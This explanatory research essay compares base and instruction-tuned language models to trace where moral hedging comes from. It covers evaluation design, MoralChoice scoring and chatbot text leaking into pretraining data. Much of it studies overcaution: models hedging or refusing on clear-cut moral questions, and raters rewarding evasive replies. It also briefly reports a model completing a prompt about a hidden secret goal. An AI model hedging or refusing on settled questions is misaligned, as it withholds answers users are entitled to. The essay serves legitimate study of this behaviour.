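# Comparing base and instruction-tuned language models to find where moral hedging comes from

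## Base models, instruction-tuned models and three possible sources of moral hedging

Moral hedging means answering a moral question without committing to a verdict, for example by listing perspectives or saying that it depends. Chatbots often hedge on questions that divide people, such as abortion, where hedging may be the most accurate answer. They sometimes also hedge on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, such as "Was it wrong to beat a child for spilling milk?" To look for the cause, researchers can give the same question to a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and to an instruction-tuned model (tuned model for short), which a developer made by training that base model to answer requests.

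Two invented replies illustrate the contrast. A base model might continue the question about the milk with "Of course it was. He was four, and his father knew better," because the question reads like a line from a memoir. A tuned model might reply that discipline is a sensitive subject, that views on it differ between families and cultures, and that much depends on context. The difference may come from the training that separates the models, but two replies are not enough to show this, because the base model could as easily have continued with a second survey question, and the tuned model might have said "yes" to a prompt that asked for one word.

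### From base model to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article, a story or a forum thread, and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Sampling repeatedly from those probabilities produces a continuation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a pretrained model to an author who has to work out how each of many different characters would speak. On that view, a base model has no single answer to the question about the milk. A priest in a novel, an anonymous forum user and a government leaflet would each answer differently, and the continuation depends on which of them the preceding text resembles.

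A developer can turn a base model into a crude assistant without further training by writing the prompt as a dialogue and having the model write the assistant's next turn. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Developers now add post-training, which is all the training done after the base model is built. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the SFT objective as maximizing the log-probability of each response given its instruction.

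Preference optimization usually follows, using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a separate reward model to people's choices, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference copy.

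Actual recipes have more steps than this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose developers published every stage. The base model goes through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then a stage for long documents. The chat version then goes through SFT, DPO and a round of reinforcement learning, each with its own dataset. Midtraining deliberately included instruction data, so even a base model may have been trained on assistant-style text.

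A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that a tuned model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The markers make a reply the likely continuation. Two chat models built on the same Mistral-7B base use different markers, and each performs much worse with the wrong ones. If the prompt leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message.

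### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

Hedging might come from the pretraining text. People often hedge in ethics textbooks, advice columns and official statements, and a model that predicts such text will reproduce the hedges. Recent web text also contains answers from earlier chatbots, which may include hedges too. Ignorance of morals is a less likely cause of hedging. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and tuned variants across 14 models and found that pretraining alone produces separate internal directions for all five categories of moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care and fairness. That result concerns what the models represent, so it leaves open whether a base model would give a verdict when asked a moral question.

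Post-training might teach evasion or strengthen it. OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), notes that the tuned model "can overly hedge" on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. The base model, GPT-3, replied that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and the ball would bounce off. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the hedging came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward epistemic humility. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) similarly reports that the company's earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

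Both accounts are old, and neither isolates clear-cut moral questions. They show how a rater's reasonable preference for caution in one kind of case can spread to cases where caution makes no sense. They also show that training need not always increase caution, since Anthropic later trained explicitly against evasiveness.

The third possible source is the prompt, which can act in two ways. One is by evoking an evasive character. If the text around the question indicates that an AI assistant is answering, both base and tuned models may be most likely to continue with whatever such assistants typically write. Marks and colleagues report a case in which a model drew on a stock AI character. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, a staple of stories about AI takeover. They think it extremely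 implausible that post-training had encouraged that particular goal.

A prompt can also keep a model from giving a verdict. A base model may continue the user's message or add three more exam questions, and a careless scorer may count the missing verdict as hedging. Forced choice, a format that accepts only one of the listed answers, can hide hedging. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, points out that a political quiz offering only "agree" and "disagree" rules out a balanced answer, so a model that would hedge in free text looks committed.

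The predictions separate most clearly when researchers compare clear-cut scenarios, on which human judges overwhelmingly agree, with ambiguous scenarios, on which informed people divide.

| Source of hedging | Base model | Tuned model | Clear-cut against ambiguous scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Hedges when the prompt clearly calls for an answer | Hedges about as often as the base model, under different post-training recipes | Mostly ambiguous scenarios, as in human writing, unless the corpus holds text that is evasive about everything |
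| Post-training | Usually gives a verdict when it answers | Hedges more than the base model, by an amount that varies with the recipe | Spreads to clear-cut scenarios if training rewarded caution whatever the question |
| Prompt format | Switches between hedging and verdicts as the surrounding text changes | Switches too, when the template or the answer format changes | An evasive character hedges on anything that sounds sensitive; a format that blocks verdicts blocks them on both kinds |

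Ambiguous scenarios are weak evidence on their own. A tuned model could hedge on euthanasia under any of the three hypotheses, or simply because it is describing a real disagreement. That simpler explanation fits hedging about the beaten child less well, so the comparison relies mostly on the clear-cut column.

### What a matched pair can identify

A base model and the tuned model made from it form a matched pair because they share all of their pretraining. If they behave differently under the same conditions, something that happened between the two checkpoints (saved states of the model) caused the difference. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) states the rule for a related question, whether models act against their own moral judgment when breaking a norm would benefit them. A gap between judgment and action comes from pretraining if the base model already has it, while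 a gap found only in the tuned model points to post-training.

"Post-training" is a broad explanation, though. Reblitz-Richardson also compared two tuned models built on the same Llama-3.1 base, one by Meta and one, called Tulu 3, by the research institute Ai2. The study took the probability a model gave to the norm-breaking option when acting, subtracted the probability it gave when judging, and measured how much an incentive increased the difference. The increase was 0.028 for Meta's model. For Tulu 3 it was 0.001, which the test could not distinguish from zero. A researcher who compared only one tuned model with the base could therefore have concluded either that post-training causes the effect or that there is no effect to explain, depending on the model chosen.

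Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version also can't show which training stage or dataset caused the hedging. Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on the same small Llama 3 base model with two different datasets. The probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 with WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, but by only 0.01 with Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions. Even a stage with no moral content might affect hedging. Olmo 3's preference data encourage concise answers, and a shorter answer has less room to survey perspectives.

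Random variation between fine-tuning runs adds to the difficulty. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, repeated the same fine-tuning with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. A single matched pair of base and instruction-tuned models includes only one fine-tuning run, so it can't show how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

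All of this assumes that the two models faced the same conditions, which identical text does not guarantee. A base model has no chat template, so the obvious way to match conditions is to give both models plain text. Reblitz-Richardson tested how this affects the tuned model. On 310 scenarios with nothing to gain from the violation, the OLMo-3 checkpoint after SFT gave the norm-breaking option 0.033 more probability when acting than when judging if the prompt used its chat template, but 0.019 less if the prompt was plain text. Because the format reversed the sign, a plain-text comparison would have attributed to post-training a caution that the model does not show in normal use. The reversal appeared in both of Ai2's recipes but not in Meta's, so no standard correction will remove it. The remedy, discussed in later sections, is to test both versions in both formats.

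Similar behavior in the two models is no safer to interpret than different behavior. If neither model condemns the beating, the tuned model may be hedging because raters liked hedges, while the base model may be imitating a parenting questionnaire. A scorer who counts "no verdict" will still record a match. If both models condemn it, they may do so only because the format was forced choice. Neither result shows that the tuned model inherited its behavior from pretraining. The InstructGPT report similarly warns that its GPT-3 samples do not fully reflect that model's ability to answer questions, because nobody had prompted it into a question-answering mode.

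A base model can also have learned more than its answers show. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal states) to tell true statements from false ones, including negated statements. The probes were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed their answers. On a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average. Neither task is moral, but a base model that gives no verdict on the milk may similarly distinguish cruelty from harmless conduct internally and fail to turn that distinction into an answer.

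### When both stages contribute

More than one of these hypotheses may be true. Pretraining may make the hedge one of many possible answers, and post-training may then make it the default. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), an early study of cognitive biases in tuned models, left open whether the biases came from pretraining, fine-tuning or both. Itzhak and colleagues went beyond the matched pair to study that question. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on the other's instruction data as well as its own.

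The result shows why a before-and-after difference can be misleading. One of their measures was belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects judgments about whether an argument is logically valid. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most OLMo-based models stayed negative and most T5-based models stayed positive. Fine-tuning made the bias visible, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction. Applying the simple rule would have attributed the bias to the instruction data, because it appeared only after fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues call the underlying tendency latent bias and its expression in answers observed bias. They did not measure moral hedging, so whether it works the same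 way is an open question.

Sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever opinion the user states, is more closely related to hedging. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the components responsible for it in Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning, with the phrasing held fixed. These components already contributed to sycophancy in the base model. The ten strongest of the early components that carry a stated opinion had an average effect of 0.116 in the tuned model, more than twice the 0.051 in the base model. Neither pretraining nor post-training alone therefore explains the tuned model's sycophancy.

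Post-training can amplify a behavior that is not the most common one in the base model. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained small models on mathematical solutions in different styles and then applied reinforcement learning. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one style and 28% in another, but switched to the second style within the first pass through the training data. When pretraining included twice as much of the first style, that style prevailed instead. By analogy, even if a base model hedges about the milk in only one continuation out of twenty, that hedging could still be the source of a tuned model's standard answer.

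Researchers should therefore sample the base model many times per scenario. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews work on reasoning in which base models trail their tuned versions when each gets a few attempts, but often catch up when each gets many, because the base models already produced the successful answers at low probability. Hedges could also be present at low probability. Researchers who sample one continuation per scenario, or take only the most likely one, would usually miss a hedge that occurs one time in twenty. They would then conclude that post-training created the hedge when it had only made it common.

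## Choosing scenarios and defining what counts as hedging

A study needs both clear-cut and ambiguous scenarios. It needs clear-cut ones because a hedge on an ambiguous scenario may simply be accurate. But if it used only clear-cut ones, a model that never hedges would get a perfect score, even if it treated assisted suicide as uncontroversial. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared people with language models on choices between two patients. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, while the models rarely expressed indecision. A study should therefore look for the cause of hedging that does not decrease when the case becomes clear.

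In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to test whether models decline to answer when they should. They gathered questions from 20 datasets and labeled each question by whether a model should abstain. For moral questions, they used the MoralChoice dataset, marking its ambiguous scenarios "should abstain" and expecting an answer to the clear-cut ones.

### Five outcomes to keep apart

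In one clear-cut scenario from MoralChoice, a lifeguard at a crowded beach can keep watch or leave the post to join friends in the water. The table gives invented replies to the question of what the lifeguard should do.

| Outcome | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about personal ethics." |
| No verdict | "Some people would stress duty and others friendship. It depends on your priorities." |
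| Verdict with caveats | "Every beach has its own rules, but stay at your post. Leaving swimmers unwatched is dangerous." |
| Verdicts that vary across samples | "Stay" in three samples, "Go and swim" in two |
| Firm but wrong verdict | "Go and swim. Your friends are waiting." |

Only the reply with no verdict counts as hedging here. A refusal also lacks a verdict, but it should be counted separately because it may come from different training examples, such as those that teach a model to turn down harmful requests. Verdicts can vary across samples even when each reply is firm, and a base model's verdicts may vary only because it writes as a different character each time. A firm but wrong verdict is a moral error, not hedging, and a scorer who checks only whether the model took a side would count it as a success.

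Caveats are the hardest part of an answer to classify when defining hedging. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models often began their answers by saying that dilemmas lack universally accepted solutions, that as models they had no personal preferences, or that context might change the judgment. A scorer who reads only the opening caveat will record hedging even when a clear judgment follows.

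Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, measured how much caveats and missing verdicts overlap. They asked seven tuned models whether people of 205 national and ethnic identities should have various rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. After reading 280 replies, they defined eight types of reply and counted three as hedging: giving an opposing view equal weight, mentioning it but playing it down, and alluding to it without elaborating. They did not count raising an opposing view only to refute it, or describing how well a country protects the right in practice. They separately scored whether each reply amounted to a "yes".

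Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the identities but failed at least once to affirm a right for only 2.4%, so most of its hedges came with a "yes" and count as verdicts with caveats in the table. GPT-4.1 Mini showed the opposite pattern, hedging at least once for 3.4% of the identities and failing at least once to affirm a right for 11.1%.

The same study shows that keyword searches can mislead. When Javed and colleagues searched for the word "yes", GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to withhold affirmation at least once for 82.5% of the identities, compared with 11.1% when language models judged the meaning of its replies. Longer word lists have a similar weakness. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) counted marker words to estimate how firmly models take a moral stance. They acknowledge that their list ignores context and only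 partly captures phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but".

### How MoralChoice works

Researchers still reuse the scenarios from MoralChoice, although it is old for the field. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues used it in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) to survey 28 models on 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. Each scenario has a short context and two possible actions. The team started from the ten rules in Bernard Gert's account of common morality, five about harm (such as "do not kill") and five about trust (such as "do not deceive").

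For the clear-cut scenarios, the researchers gave GPT-4 one rule at a time and asked for situations with two possible actions, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it and is plainly worse. GPT-4 produced 1,142 drafts. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent cases, then asked three annotators from the data-labeling company Surge AI whether the first action was clearly preferable. They used the majority vote to decide which scenarios to keep.

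The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand, ten for each rule, and had text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, generate 2,000 more from samples of five handwritten ones. They reviewed the results themselves and kept 680. Annotators marked which rules each action broke but were not asked whether the scenarios were ambiguous.

Models often change their answers when the wording changes, so the team presented every scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the actions in both orders. Depending on the template, the model had to answer "A" or "B", repeat its preferred action word for word, or answer "yes" or "no" to whether it preferred one action over the other. The team sampled five replies per form for clear-cut scenarios and ten for ambiguous ones. They then used matching rules to assign each reply to an action, so that "A" and "I would choose option A" count as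 the same choice.

The measures build on one another:

- Action likelihood is the total probability of all the replies that express a choice of a given action: p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), where x is the question and the sum runs over every reply s that means "I choose a". In practice it is the share of valid sampled replies that choose a. Its average over the six forms is the marginal action likelihood.
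- Action entropy measures how evenly the choices split: H = −Σ p(a | x) log₂ p(a | x). With two actions, it is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits evenly. An 80/20 split gives about 0.7. The same formula applied to the marginal likelihoods gives the marginal action entropy.
- Question-form consistency measures whether the six forms agree. It is 1 minus the average divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each form's likelihoods and their overall average. Identical results in all six forms give 1. If three forms always produce one action and three always produce the other, consistency is 0.

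On clear-cut scenarios, most models usually chose the action the annotators preferred, though some of the smallest did not do so reliably. Other exceptions often involved sport or games. For example, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024), a summary of the project, reports that 11 of the 28 models chose to fake a foul in basketball.

On ambiguous scenarios most models split their choices, but seven usually leaned clearly to one side, with an average marginal entropy of 0.7. The seven included GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Models trained on human preferences were thus more decisive. Scherrer and colleagues hypothesized that this training had instilled preferences that carried over to ambiguous cases, but they did not test the idea. Size could also explain the difference, because all seven were large for their model families and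 one of them, Google's Flan-T5-XL, had received only supervised fine-tuning on academic tasks.

Developers had already fine-tuned all 28 models in the survey to follow instructions or hold a dialogue. With no base models, the survey cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training on hedging. It also suppressed hedging. In early trials, some models replied that as AI assistants they could not make a decision involving ethical considerations, so the researchers added instructions that limited the models to the permitted answers and forbade openings such as "I cannot". They then excluded any reply that their matching rules could not assign to an action.

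Some models refused despite the instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's PaLM 2 refused relatively often on ambiguous scenarios, but both still count among the seven decisive models because they leaned clearly to one side when they answered, and the likelihoods exclude refusals. On clear-cut scenarios, only PaLM 2 tended to refuse, returning an empty reply to about 1% of queries. That figure doesn't measure how often models hedge when the instructions allow it. Several small models copied "I cannot" from the instructions and followed it with random text, which a keyword search would have counted as refusal.

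### Why entropy does not measure hedging

When a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a given question form, the researchers set the action likelihood for that form to 0.5. This is reasonable in a survey of preferences, but it makes very different behavior look the same. For example, suppose five imaginary models answer one clear-cut scenario in all six question forms. The values for random choice are those it would approach with many samples.

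| Behavior | Marginal action likelihood | Marginal action entropy | Question-form consistency | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the action listed first | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Never gives a valid answer | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Hedges four times in five, then picks the better action | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Always picks the better action | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

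The model that always picks the first action gets 0.5 because the researchers reverse the order in half the forms. The random model gets 0.5 because it picks each action half the time, and the model that never answers gets 0.5 by rule. Measuring consistency identifies the model that follows option order, a bias that needs separate treatment, but it doesn't distinguish random choice from never answering.

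Entropy works even less well as a hedging score for the model that hedges four times in five. The matching rules discard its four hedges, leaving one valid reply, which names the better action. That action's share of valid replies is therefore 1.0, and entropy is 0, the value for perfect certainty, although 80% of the replies contain no verdict.

Shi and Scherrer explicitly define certainty as how reliably a model picks the same option, and say they did not consider how confident its answers sound. Entropy is a good measure of how much a model's verdicts vary across samples, but it does not measure hedging. Answers with low entropy can contain almost any amount of hedging.

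### A hedging score

A better score counts hedges directly. The researcher asks for a judgment in free text, samples each scenario many times and gives each reply one label: refusal, no verdict, verdict with caveats, plain verdict, or failure to address the question. The last label is needed because base models may continue with another exam question instead of answering. The no-verdict rate is the number of replies labeled "no verdict" divided by the number that address the question, including refusals. The researcher calculates this rate separately for clear-cut and ambiguous scenarios, reports refusals and failures to address the question alongside it, and checks correctness and variation among the replies that give verdicts.

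If a model gives no verdict in 3% of its replies to clear-cut scenarios and 60% of its replies to ambiguous ones, it is distinguishing between the two. Rates of 55% and 60% would mean that it hedges almost regardless of the question, which is the failure being studied. Rates of 2% and 2% would mean that it hardly ever hedges, which may also be a failure when the scenario is ambiguous.

The gap between the hedging rates on clear-cut and ambiguous cases is informative, but it can hide a rise in both rates. If a base model hedges on 5% of clear-cut cases and 30% of ambiguous ones, and its tuned version hedges on 40% and 65%, the gap is 25 percentage points for both models, even though hedging on clear-cut cases rose by 35 points. For a matched pair, the main result is therefore the change in the clear-cut rate, reported with the change in the ambiguous rate to show whether hedging rose on both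 kinds of case.

Adding an option such as "cannot say" to a forced choice is risky because the option itself can lead models to abstain when they could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment that took questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models then averaged about 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked to explain their abstentions, they attributed at least 94.6% of them to the question being unanswerable, so a model's own account of why it hedged is also poor evidence.

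When a study collects thousands of free-text replies, another language model usually judges them. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Three features of their method would cause problems in a study of moral hedging. First, they define abstention broadly enough to include communicating uncertainty or caveats, so a clear verdict with a disclaimer can count as abstaining. Second, their human annotators distinguished full from partial abstention, but the automated judge could only answer "yes" or "no". Third, the judge's prompt included whether a model should abstain on the question. A judge with that information might label the same reply an abstention on an ambiguous scenario and an answer on a clear-cut one, which would inflate the measured difference in hedging between the two kinds of scenario.

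Small judging errors matter most where hedging is rare. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of firm verdicts, a model that hedges in 1% of its replies to clear-cut scenarios will seem to hedge in about 6%. Javed and colleagues guarded against this by using judges from two companies and counting a hedge only when both flagged one. This rule misses some real hedges.

### Who decides that a case is settled

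The scheme depends on the scenario labels, and three annotators' answers are weak evidence that people overwhelmingly agree. In MoralChoice, all three gave the same answer about clear preference on 90% of low-ambiguity items, but a scenario needed only two votes to stay. If 70% of people think a case is clear, at least two of three randomly chosen annotators will call it clear 78% of the time, and all three will 34% of the time. About 90% of the annotators lived in the United States and the rest in other English-speaking countries, and Scherrer and colleagues caution that their preferences may not extend to other cultures.

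The ambiguous labels are weaker still, because they rest on the researchers' own review. In one "ambiguous" scenario, a friend who is not enrolled in your course offers to write your final paper for money. In another, your employer is illegally spraying crops with a banned pesticide, and you can expose this or stay silent. Many readers would find both choices easy. A model that gives a firm verdict on them may be right, which makes the preference-trained models' decisiveness harder to interpret.

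The two sets differ in more than ambiguity. Contexts average 15 words in the clear-cut set and 36 in the ambiguous one, and different models drafted the two sets. If a model hedges more on the ambiguous set, the cause might be length or style. Writing the scenarios in pairs would remove this problem. For example, a lifeguard could leave the beach to swim with friends in one version and to help an injured child on the road behind the beach in the other.

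A study of hedging should also ask whether an act was wrong. MoralChoice's "A or B" template uses the question "Which of the following would you do?", but predicting what someone would do is different from judging it. A base model that continues in the voice of an ordinary basketball player might choose to fake the foul without implying that faking is right. Shi and Scherrer speculate that models pick such minor deceptions because people in the pretraining text often commit them.

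Researchers can also use a document to decide which cases are settled. Javed and colleagues use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they say has broad agreement across cultures, and count any hedge about a right it lists as a failure. No model hedged about slavery or torture. Across the models, hedging was most common on the right to take part in elections, and failure to affirm was most common on the right to return to one's country. The researchers conclude that the models reflect real-world politics more than human rights law. Someone who defines "settled" by what people actually agree on could take the same results as a sign that the models rightly hedge where people disagree.

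Agreement among people is a better standard than a legal document for studying what causes hedging. The pretraining hypothesis predicts that a base model will hedge where human writers hedge, and a legal document does not show where they do. A study of how models ought to behave has more reason to use a legal document.

### Irrelevant text can change clear-cut answers

A model's answer to a scenario may not be stable even when all humans agree on the scenario. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before MoralChoice scenarios. The stories had no bearing on the moral question. Ten were pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant, all from a psychological database. In an unpleasant one, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve at a train station. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party.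 The word "Later" then introduces the scenario. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty.

They calculated the share of the combined probability of "A" and "B" that went to the action that follows the moral rule, and averaged it over both orders of the options. The table gives this average for clear-cut scenarios.

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
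|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 72.3% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 65.5% | 60.2% | 58.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, tuned | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, base | 72.3% | 64.8% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (tuned only) | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The tuned Llama model's result fell the most, by about 30 points, but most of that fall was not due to emotion. A neutral story alone lowered it by 20 points, and an unpleasant one lowered it by another 9. Neutral stories did not lower the tuned Qwen model's result, but unpleasant ones lowered it by 12 points. GPT-4.1's result barely changed. The effect was large in two small models and may be much weaker in strong ones.

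Tuning had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Changing the story from neutral to unpleasant lowered the scores of the tuned Llama and Qwen models more than those of their base versions, while the two Gemma models' scores fell by about the same amount. The base models' lower scores on neutral stories are also hard to interpret. A strong bias toward the letter "A" would pull the average over both answer orders toward 50%, so a model that scores 72% doesn't necessarily favor the wrong act in more than a quarter of cases.

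These figures do not measure hedging, because the prompt again forbade "I cannot" and the calculation ignored every token except the two letters. Shaw and colleagues also tested models on 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with "more information required" as one of five allowed verdicts. No model gave that verdict an average probability above 0.05%. Offering an "Unknown" option can inflate abstention, but models do not always assign much probability to an option that avoids judgment.

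Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context raised the tuned Qwen model's score with unpleasant stories from 86.1% to 95.9%, but the tuned Llama model's score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.2%. Letting Qwen reason before answering helped more reliably in a small test of 50 scenarios, raising its score with unpleasant stories from 88.0% to 98.2%. Researchers who give a base model example questions to get it to answer at all are also adding irrelevant text. They should give the tuned model the same examples and measure no-verdict rates with several different sets of them.

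## Checking what the base model was trained on

Comparing a base model with its tuned version separates the effects of pretraining and post-training only if the base model has not already learned from chatbots. Many recent base models have been trained on chatbot replies, and they may hedge because those chatbots hedged. A researcher who finds hedging in both versions could then wrongly attribute it to the way people write. The comparison would also understate the effect of assistant training, because the base model has already had some.

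### How assistant text reaches a base model

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted its replies across the web, and developers' crawlers collect those pages as training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, and notes that nobody can rule out that newer models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output.

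*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces where models' denials of consciousness come from, partly by counting stock chatbot phrases in two large training corpora. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a corpus of 383 billion tokens that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. In Dolma v1.7, a newer corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, it occurs about 730 times, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. "I don't have personal opinions", which is closer to moral hedging, occurs roughly 100 times. Both counts understate the amount of chatbot text, since most chatbot replies contain neither phrase.

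The base version of Ai2's OLMo 2 didn't use a chatbot's wording to deny being conscious, even after training on four trillion tokens. Šekrst had expected the newer web text to make it do so. Across the training run, the one-billion-parameter base model wrote as an AI in the first person 765 times, and 74% of those cases came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. The model seems to have learned from scattered transcripts and stories how to write as a chatbot when prompted, but not to do so by default. A base model might similarly hedge on moral questions only when the prompt mentions an assistant, but Šekrst tested small models and asked about consciousness rather than morals.

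Developers also add assistant text deliberately. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text for its Qwen2 models and mixed in "high-quality multi-task instruction data", according to passages from the Qwen2 technical report that readers quoted in comments on *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). Text written by a model can pass on that model's phrasing, and instruction data teach the base model to answer questions directly.

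Private training data caused problems for research on later Qwen models. Some researchers raised the benchmark scores of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models through reinforcement learning with random rewards, which should help only if the models had already seen material similar to the benchmarks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this contamination a substantial confounder in early work on those models, but adds that nobody can prove exactly what caused the gains.

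According to the Gemma 2 report, Google's developers filtered the pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". A filter like this might remove defenses of cruelty, which would make the base model's verdicts more reliable. It might also remove angry condemnations that describe the cruelty in detail, leaving a larger share of cautious official prose. Without access to the removed text, a researcher can't tell which effect is larger.

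### What Olmo 3's developers put into the base model

Ettinger and colleagues disclose far more about Olmo 3, Ai2's next model family. In the first stage of pretraining, 76% of the tokens came from web pages, 14% from scientific PDFs and 7% from code. Most of the rest was mathematical text. The team kept chat and question-and-answer datasets out of this stage, partly because such data have an outsized effect on benchmark scores and would have obscured the effect of other sources.

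Chatbots could still influence this stage in two ways. The web crawl ran until the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so it may include text that chatbots wrote. The team also trained a classifier to score the quality of web pages, and three of its four sources of good examples were chatbot datasets: OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat-200k and WildChat-1M. The fourth, ELI5, contains explanations that people wrote on Reddit. The team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times, so pages that read like chatbot answers may make up a larger share of the training data than of the web. Because the classifier is public, a researcher could use it to score hedged and firm answers to the same moral question and check whether it also favors hedging.

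The instruction data came in the next stage, midtraining, along with other text written by language models.

| Material | Share of midtraining tokens | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4% | Mostly the highest-scoring documents from the first stage, plus a newer crawl of science-heavy sites |
| Code | 20.0% | Half from public repositories, half Python that a language model had rewritten |
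| Mathematics | 19.2% | Synthetic problems, solutions and rewritten web pages |
| Questions and answers | 13.9% | Language models wrote these from Reddit threads, Wikipedia and other web text |
| Thinking traces | 8.3% | Step-by-step reasoning by models such as GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini |
| Instruction data | 6.1% | 5.0% from Flan, a set of academic tasks, and 1.1% from Tülu 3's fine-tuning conversations |

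The Tülu 3 conversations matter most for hedging because Ai2 collected them to teach a model how an assistant replies. Šekrst found "as an AI language model" 2,664 times per billion tokens in a close variant of that dataset. At the same rate, the 1.1 billion tokens of these conversations in Olmo 3's midtraining data would contain the phrase about 2,900 times. That is 29 times per billion tokens of all midtraining data, about 100 times the rate in Dolma. The true figure may differ because Olmo 3's midtraining used a larger version of the dataset, which included conversations Ai2 had filtered out of the Tülu 3 release. The Olmo 3 paper also cites evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training, so a small amount of text in midtraining could have a large effect.

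The team removed the chat markers from these conversations and separated the messages with blank lines. In a trial that kept the markers, the base model wrote them into its own answers, and its score on a set of school math problems fell from 49% to zero because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With the markers removed, the finished base model has seen many assistant exchanges that look like ordinary paragraphs. A plain-text question followed by a blank line may already make it answer like an assistant, which affects how researchers should prompt the base and instruction-tuned versions.

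Other developers also have good reason to include instruction data and thinking traces in midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues compared two midtraining runs of equal length, and the run that included them scored higher in every benchmark category, averaging 50.7 compared with 48.8 for the run without them.

### Refusals in base models

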